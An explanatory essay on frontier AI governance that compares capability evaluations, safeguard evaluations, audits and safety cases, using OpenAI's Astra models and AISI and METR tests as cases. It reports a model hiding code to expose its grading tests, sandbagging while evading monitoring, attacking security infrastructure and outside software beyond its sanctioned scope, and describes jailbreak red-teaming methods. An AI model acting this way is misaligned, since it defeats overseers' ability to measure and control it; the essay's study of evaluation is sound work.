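# How capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations, standards, audits, market surveillance, incident reporting and enforcement differ in frontier AI governance

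## Safety claims and the instruments that test them

Frontier AI governance covers the rules, institutions and practices through which companies and governments manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Much of this work consists of checking developers' claims. When a company says a new model is safe enough to release, customers, regulators and the public need a way to find out whether it is. The seven main instruments for checking such claims are capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations, standards, third-party audits, market surveillance, incident reporting and enforcement. They differ in what they examine, the evidence they produce and the authority behind them, though people often confuse them.

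All seven instruments concern safety claims, which are testable statements about a model, a deployed system or a company's practices. "We take safety seriously" is not a safety claim because it is too vague to test.

### What one claim contains

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI made a claim that does qualify, about Astra, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework is a published safety policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each level requires. Anyone checking the claim would have to settle at least seven separate matters.

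A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers seek its best performance, usually with safeguards reduced or removed. Such evaluations produce findings like OpenAI's conclusion that Astra reaches "Critical", the level at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host machine.

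A safeguard evaluation tests how much effort it takes to obtain harmful help from a system despite its safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model out of its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, separates capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations by timing. Developers test for maximum capability before adding safeguards, then test the safeguards once they are in place and again whenever the safeguards change or the model gains a new tool.

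OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. This is a propensity evaluation, a test of what a model tends to do unprompted. It doesn't measure how hard it would be for a criminal to misuse Astra.

None of these figures shows that the remaining risk is small enough. A refusal rate of 91.5% might be adequate or far too low, depending on how many people try, what gets through and how much of that other safeguards catch. Judging it requires a standard, an agreed statement of what a developer must do or achieve. In this case, OpenAI applied a framework it had written itself.

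OpenAI selected and published the results, and a reader of the post cannot inspect the logs behind them to check whether the account is true. In a third-party audit, an independent party with access to non-public information systematically examines whether a company's claims are true and whether it meets the relevant standards.

A true safety claim can also become outdated. The AI commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of two later models after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that resistance had fallen from one release to the next. Providers track their own products after release through post-market monitoring. Market surveillance is carried out by a public authority, which checks that products on the market comply with the law and can order corrections.

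Some protections will fail anyway. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (not Astra) running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Incident reporting is the duty to notify an authority of events whose harm or danger meets a legal definition, so that people outside the company learn of a failure. Enforcement is the use of legal power to make a company fix a problem it will not fix by itself, or to penalise it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI late in 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

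### Model, system and organisation

These instruments differ in whether they examine a model, a system or an organisation. A model is the trained network, the set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus everything around it in use: standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools, memory, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. The organisation is the company that builds and runs both, including its decision-making, security, staff and any other models it keeps.

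The same model can be part of several systems, as Astra is. OpenAI restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers, with a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. Astra's published benchmark scores for exploit-writing reflect Daybreak Blue access, so they do not describe the product ordinary customers get.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from a part, and describes several ways to make it. An auditor might examine the flagship product but not an internal research model with wider permissions. The configuration can change after the test, and swapping a filter or switching on a tool alters the risk even when the weights stay the same. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still enable harm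 once software chains many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. Finally, a company may guard its public interface well but its weights badly, so that a thief can run the stolen model without safeguards.

From this they conclude that auditors can best reach confident findings by assessing the company as a whole, through three lenses: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Their argument is convincing about what narrow tests miss, but less so about what anyone can do at present. The same paper's survey of practice up to December 2025 found that outside assessments concentrated on technical systems, often on models alone, and rarely covered organisational practices.

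Even a thorough test of a system measures real-world harm only indirectly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people can accomplish with those outputs. A model may supply a correct laboratory protocol that is easy to find elsewhere or that the user lacks the skill to follow. Evaluators cannot measure the risk of a biological attack by staging one, so they measure proxies, such as the accuracy of answers or the planning time a user saves. These results support a claim about real risk only with further argument.

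### Verification, evaluation, assessment and audit

Four terms for checking also need definitions, and Brundage and colleagues offer usable ones. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of models, systems or the organisations that run them. *Assessment* covers work that involves either or both. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It aims to provide assurance that the organisation's information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

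For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence their findings deserve.

Astra's refusal rate illustrates the differences between verification, evaluation and auditing. Rerunning OpenAI's tests to check the 91.5% figure would be verification. Writing new jailbreaks and testing Astra against them would be evaluation. An auditor might do both, and would also read internal records, ask how OpenAI chose its tests, and judge all of this against a standard. The standard matters because a claim can be true without being useful evidence of safety, such as a company's statement that it "thought about safety" before release.

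Other sources use these terms much more loosely. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report on OpenAI's testing methods, uses the term adversarial "auditors" for AI agents that search for misbehaviour in other models. The agents' results depend on their access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. By the definitions above, these agents perform evaluations rather than audits, because they examine no company records and certify nothing. OpenAI, by contrast, uses "assessments" for work by outside firms that will see source code and training data, which is the kind of access an audit needs. CSET notes that "red-teaming", meaning adversarial testing, has no settled definition either.

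The term "evaluation" causes the most trouble because developers use it for capability tests, refusal tests and safeguard tests. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines a possible consequence in the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a release) for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI tested how persuasive the model was in text and in voice. It rated voice low risk and found that text "marginally" crossed into medium risk, but the scorecard gave only a single label, "Medium". The label followed OpenAI's rules, but a reader who saw only the label would not know that the results were split or how close the text result was to the boundary.

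### Safety cases

A developer that wants others to accept a safety claim has to connect its evidence to the claim, usually through a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an ordered argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular setting and use. The argument breaks the main claim into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

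On their account, a safety case has four parts. The *objectives* state what must be true for the system to be safe enough. In their illustrative sketch, the developer must show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The *arguments* explain why the system meets the objectives, the *evidence* supports the arguments, and the *scope* sets the conditions under which the case holds. For example, the sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and the developer must write a new case once improvement exceeds that allowance.

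The simplest safety argument is inability, meaning that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. OpenAI gave up that argument in cybersecurity when it placed Astra at the Critical level. Buhl and colleagues list two other arguments, that effective safeguards are in place and that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. OpenAI's post similarly describes protections against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model. But Buhl and colleagues would also require the developer to do something harder, which is to explain why following its safety framework keeps risk acceptably low. The framework is a policy for the whole organisation, and showing that the developer followed it does not complete a safety case for a particular system.

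*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out safety engineers' objection to how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases. In Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and in other industries, engineers build the case from the start of development and maintain it until decommissioning. AI safety cases mostly address the point of deployment and rely on tests having found nothing alarming. The paper observes that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that passing the test flights is only part of the argument for their safety. Without such work during development, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

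The criticism is fair to most of the early work, though Buhl and colleagues mentioned safety cases that begin before development and change over a system's life. Practice has since moved some way towards the engineers' position. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", conceding that the company does not yet produce them.

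Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to a safety case in form. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support that judgement, but each is weaker on its own, and two support only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are, and a structured argument exposes that kind of step to a reviewer. It is harder to establish whether making such an argument makes systems safer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have long relied on them.

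### Five properties for comparing the instruments

Five properties are enough to distinguish the instruments: the object examined, the question answered, the evidence produced, who acts and with what authority, and when. The table applies them to three checks on OpenAI: the refusal test from the Astra announcement, a pair of assessments by METR, and California's lawsuit. METR is a non-profit evaluator and one of four outside organisations with which OpenAI signed access agreements late in 2026.

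| Property | Astra refusal test | METR's assessments | California's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The model's trained refusals | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The company's conduct and culture |
| Question answered | How often does Astra refuse forbidden cyber requests? | Does the model behave as intended, and does the monitoring work? | Is the company legally answerable for its failures? |
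| Evidence produced | A percentage | Independent findings and a report | Court filings and, eventually, a ruling |
| Who acts, with what authority | OpenAI, under its own policy | METR, by agreement with OpenAI | The state attorney general, under the law |
| When | Before release | Around a training run | After incidents |

The row on authority is the easiest to overlook, because an assessor can have extensive access to a developer without any authority over it. OpenAI promised its outside assessors model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, monitoring systems and conversations with its engineers, ITPro reports. Few outsiders have ever seen so much of a frontier developer. But OpenAI chose to let them in, partly to honour its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. California's attorney general can sue without OpenAI's consent,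 and a court that finds against the company can order it to change.

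## What capability evaluations measure

OpenAI's claim about Astra starts from a judgement of what the model could do if nothing restricted it, and capability evaluations supply the evidence for that judgement. The evaluator begins with a threat model, builds tasks that stand in for the threat, tries to elicit the model's best performance, scores the attempts and compares the scores with a threshold. A different choice at any of these steps can change the result, in one recent case by a factor of more than twenty.

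### From threat model to threshold

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and how much of the work an AI system would do for them. A common one in cybersecurity involves an attacker who already has access to part of a company's network and directs an AI model to take over the rest. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has based several tests on this threat model.

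The tasks have to resemble the threat closely enough to be informative. Capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, test single skills, but real intrusions chain dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

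Tasks also become less useful once their solutions appear in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits from known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen the answers, and built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test.

Elicitation is the effort spent on tools, prompting and training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. The computing budget matters as much as any of these. Evaluators measure it in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens on its suite of shorter cyber tasks to compare models from different years. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks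 on every attempt under that cap, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. Someone who saw only the capped result might have concluded that the model could not solve the sixth task.

Evaluators usually switch off safeguards as well, because a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure. Safeguard evaluations test how well the refusals hold up.

Scoring can be all-or-nothing or give partial credit. On The Last Ones, AISI counts both completed attacks and the number of steps a model gets through. The step count makes it possible to compare models that never finish. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 16 of the 32 steps without completing the attack.

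The last step is to compare the results with a threshold, which takes some judgement. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, so no benchmark score converts directly into a level. OpenAI based its judgement on benchmarks and expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system.

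### What ten attempts can show

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Ten attempts are too few to show that its underlying success rate is close to 30%. The standard way to express this uncertainty is an exact 95% confidence interval, which includes every success rate that would not make the observed result too surprising. Here, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

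AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the earlier checkpoint's. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly 37% of such comparisons. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer checkpoint completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before.

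Suppose instead that a model had failed all ten attempts. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That probability stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. After ten failures, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 26% of the time. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of tests. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

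A low success rate is only limited reassurance when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. This assumes that a failed attempt alerts nobody. That was true of AISI's early ranges because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real company might notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out.

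The intervals also apply only to the network that AISI built. More runs on The Last Ones would give a more precise success rate there, but would not show how often the model would succeed on a bank's network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model could do the same against well-defended systems.

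### Why a failure proves less than a success

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the evaluator gave the model too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions, or that the model got stuck on something incidental.

Cooling Tower, for example, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. When the first Mythos checkpoint failed to complete it, AISI warned against concluding that the checkpoint was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of the range. The later checkpoint succeeded, which confirmed the warning, and there was no new product release between the two tests.

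A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. Although Astra did this only on instruction, the result weakens any argument that rests on low scores. Zvi raises the concern about the later GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results on one set of biology tests fell slightly. OpenAI had also disclosed that this model showed more signs of recognizing when it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness. The drop may well be noise, and the scores alone cannot show whether it is. Zvi presents sandbagging as a general worry rather than a finding.

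Two outside assessments of GPT-6 Astra show that failing one set of tasks implies little about performance on another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark of real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra failed most of its medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top "Elite" category. AISI built Zero Energy, a much harder successor to The Last Ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this range as a company network whose security design had passed review and which had no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke through in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that its true success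 rate on that range is above about 78%.

Successes need checking too, because a model may have solved an easier problem than the one the evaluator meant to set. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways this happened with Zero Energy. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the range had automated defences but no security team. The models broke into the network as it was set up, but the results do not show that they could have broken into the network AISI had designed, or into one that people were monitoring.

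### When the scoring rule decides the answer

When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had a different problem, which was deciding what counted as a success. METR measures software ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert two hours.

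GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

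| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with engineering skill when it may only have found the answer, although breaking into a test's hidden files is also a skill that matters for cybersecurity. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a highly capable model.

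METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this conclusion on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under assessment. The conclusion may well have been correct, but it was a forecast from indirect evidence.

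### Testing what people can do with a model's help

These cyber tests are based on threat models in which the AI system does most of the work itself. In biology, the worry is more often that a model could help an unskilled person do something that used to require training. Testing this means measuring uplift, the difference between what people achieve with AI and what similar people achieve without it.

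The most thorough public attempt so far is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

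Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%) and five without it did (6.6%), so there was no sign of uplift on the main outcome. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

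These results are less reassuring than they appear. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a real and worrying effect.

In the trial, models that outscored experts on written biology tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. Participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much models help untrained people, while their trial may understate what more practised users could achieve.

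The trial's other limit is its age. It ran from June to August 2025 and finished a year before OpenAI released Astra. It mostly tested models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate even for that period, and it cannot show that current models give novices no meaningful help. Such a trial takes months to run and longer to analyse, so its findings will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

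### Ability and propensity

A capability evaluation can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, but not whether it would do so unprompted, which is what a propensity evaluation tests. In a capability evaluation, the tester tries as hard as possible to get the model to perform the task. Doing that in a propensity evaluation would spoil the result, so the tester sets up a situation and watches what the model does.

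AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its release, after several incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets during cyber evaluations. It wanted to find out whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise, particularly through supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI describes giving the model an ordinary cyber evaluation in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so that no action had a real effect. AISI also switched off the classifiers that would normally block attacks.

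Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify which targets were in scope. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its own judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

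The 29.2% rate at which Astra attacked outside software applies to these scenarios, not to ordinary sessions. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model may behave differently if it spots signs of a simulation. The figure also depends partly on ability, not only propensity. Completing an attack takes skill, so a less capable model with the same propensity could score lower.

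OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. In scenarios designed to tempt the models into misbehaving, only GPT-5.6 Sol did so. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor to take destructive or unauthorised actions in simulated browsing and office work. Both sets of results can be accurate. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, so a single success is informative, whereas a propensity evaluation estimates how often a model behaves in a certain way, which depends on the situations the tester chose. Astra may have learned to respect restrictions in the kinds of situation OpenAI tested and still violate them in others.

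A model may also have a clean record because it has learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved far less than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse things too. Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's trap tests could reflect better training or better recognition of traps. METR argues that outsiders cannot tell which through ordinary testing before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

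### Classifying a model before the evidence is complete

Because a model's failure on an evaluation proves so little, a developer can rarely show that the model is below a danger threshold. Many developers therefore treat a model as dangerous when they "cannot rule out" that it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra. It first announced that the model might reach the Critical cyber level, and delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened protections and gathered more evidence. On 1 September 2026 it confirmed the classification, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

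The reasoning depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding strong safeguards to a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model without them does 50. Adding the safeguards then does less expected harm whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. Ten failed attempts by the model on a test range will rarely reduce the chance to that level.

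Precaution has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work at launch, including the work of people who defend systems against attack. The label also doesn't distinguish a model that has demonstrably crossed a threshold from one that only might have, so readers have to look at the evidence behind it. For Astra's final classification, that evidence included working attacks.

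Developers also judge how much doubt means they "cannot rule out" a capability. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High, one level below Critical, for biological and chemical risks. Zvi doubted that the model deserved the Critical label in biology but was not confident that it didn't. Under a strict reading of "cannot rule out", that much doubt would require a Critical classification. In practice, developers apply the principle to doubts they consider serious, and outsiders may disagree about which doubts are serious.

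### Abilities that no test has covered

Even a well-run evaluation covers only one version of a model, with the tools available at the time, on tasks that someone thought to build. After release, users may find better prompts or connect the model to new software, and the developer may update it. No set of tests can therefore rule out abilities that will appear later or that nobody looked for.

One response is to leave a safety margin by acting as if a model had reached a threshold while its test results are still below it. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvement in prompting and tools. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A one-year margin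 would have to cover a 2.8-fold increase under the first estimate and a 5.9-fold increase under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The other reply is to test repeatedly, including between releases. This would have caught the jump between the two Mythos checkpoints, which a single test at launch would have missed. But it works only while the tests remain hard enough. Without a token cap, the best models solve nearly everything in AISI's suite of shorter tasks, so the suite can no longer measure their abilities. Replacements take time to build and may not last. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI also stressed that the results show the models' minimum abilities and that the maximum is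 still unknown.

Margins and repeated tests are reasonable ways to deal with steady growth in abilities that evaluators already track. They help much less with abilities or misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. AISI based its supply-chain scenarios on past incidents and found them a valuable guide to what a new model might do. It described spotting failures that no earlier model had shown as an "urgent and open technical question".

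## How safeguard evaluations test a system's protections

Safeguard evaluations become necessary when capability evaluations show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone break into a network or make a weapon, or leave enough doubt that the developer has to assume it does. If the model lacks such abilities, its developer has little reason to test whether users can talk it into using them. Once the developer can no longer rely on an inability argument, that the model cannot do the harmful thing, it needs a mitigation argument, that users cannot get the model to do it, or at least that too few will succeed to matter.

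According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three models in that family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and relies on safeguards to reduce the risk. Astra's release depends on safeguards even more, because OpenAI places it one level higher in cybersecurity.

In a safeguard evaluation, testers put the safeguards back and try to defeat them, whereas in a capability evaluation they try to help the model succeed. The most useful result is a measure of how difficult the attack is, such as the hours or money it takes. There is rarely any doubt that a skilled attacker can defeat the safeguards, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes successful attacks on every system the institute had tested.

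### AISI's five steps and three kinds of safeguard

In February 2025, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a five-step process for developers. The first step is to state what the safeguards must achieve. For example, a usage policy might forbid people to use a model for malicious cyberattacks. AISI asks the developer to turn that rule for users into a requirement that its safeguards prevent such use, and to specify which attackers it has in mind. The choice of attacker matters because the same test results might show that a system can stop a lone amateur but not an intelligence service.

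The second step is to write down the planned safeguards, which AISI divides into three kinds:

- *System safeguards* stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Refusal training and classifiers belong here.
- *Access safeguards* keep dangerous users out altogether, for example through identity checks and account bans.
- *Maintenance safeguards* keep the other two kinds working over time, for example through rewards for people who report new jailbreaks and rapid fixes once they do.

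Each kind of safeguard needs its own test. A refusal test does not show how quickly a banned user can return with a new account, and neither a refusal test nor a test of account bans shows how long a newly discovered weakness goes unfixed. AISI leaves out security against theft of the model.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work, using red-teaming, existing sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks after release. In the fifth, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI recommends asking outsiders to critique that justification and publishing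 a version without sensitive details.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Developers need to be clear about which safeguards a test covers, because results for different safeguards can suggest very different amounts of progress. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 on the model alone, without the classifiers used in production, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had also added classifiers that monitor the model as it works and can interrupt an unsafe answer, and it reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Neither result shows how long an attacker would need to defeat the whole system.

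The tenfold figure is also weak because a developer can always block more attacks by wrongly blocking more legitimate requests. A safeguard evaluation that counts only successful attacks would give a perfect score to a system that refused everything. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, who can retry a prompt on a less capable model.

The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI published for Astra also measures the model's own refusals, and other protections are layered on top of these. The rate doesn't account for an attacker's persistence or the effort it takes to persist, which increases when a system bans suspicious accounts.

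### Measuring how much effort an attack takes

AISI's five steps do not specify how strong safeguards must be. The institute addressed that question in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about what developers should measure and what result is good enough for a given level of risk. The post introduced *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a detailed example by researchers from AISI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. The paper follows a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold.

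They consider only one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need to carry it out. This is hard to do well when there are many ways to cause the harm. In that case, Clymer and colleagues suggest, the developer could choose tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If people cannot get help with those, they probably cannot get help with the rest.

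The developer recruits a red team to try to get those requests fulfilled while the safeguards are running. A red team that is bored or has a conflict of interest would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, so the developer needs to set incentives carefully. Contractors receive a wage plus a bonus for success, hold no shares in the company, and lose their place if they do much worse than their peers. Participants in a public bounty programme earn money only when they succeed.

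The rules are meant to help the red team do better than the novices it represents, so that the results understate the strength of the safeguards. Red team members can choose the easiest requests first and use any resource a novice could afford. They submit answers for grading and see their scores, which range from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answers). A real novice gets no such feedback and might lose weeks following a wrong answer.

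Each red teamer's work produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. A slow, steady climb would mean that every request takes fresh effort. A curve that stays flat and then rises sharply would suggest that the red teamer had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate what longer efforts would achieve.

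**Account bans.** If the developer banned red teamers as it would ban customers, they would spend much of the test getting new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal approaches that the team cannot try. As a hypothetical example, if replacing an account takes 10 hours and a red teamer would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 30 hours to that person's total.

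Fixes to the safeguards cause a similar distortion. The developer in the example updates its defences every 24 hours, so a red teamer with a working jailbreak could finish the whole list before the next update, while a novice doing slow practical work could use only a few answers a day. The test therefore also runs the updates after every three requests that the red teamer gets through.

### Turning effort into risk

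The curves show how much time an attacker must spend evading the safeguards. If that is more time than the assistant's help would save, a novice gains nothing by trying, and the curves alone are enough to judge the risk. In less clear cases, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to convert time into risk.

For any situation, the model calculates yearly risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

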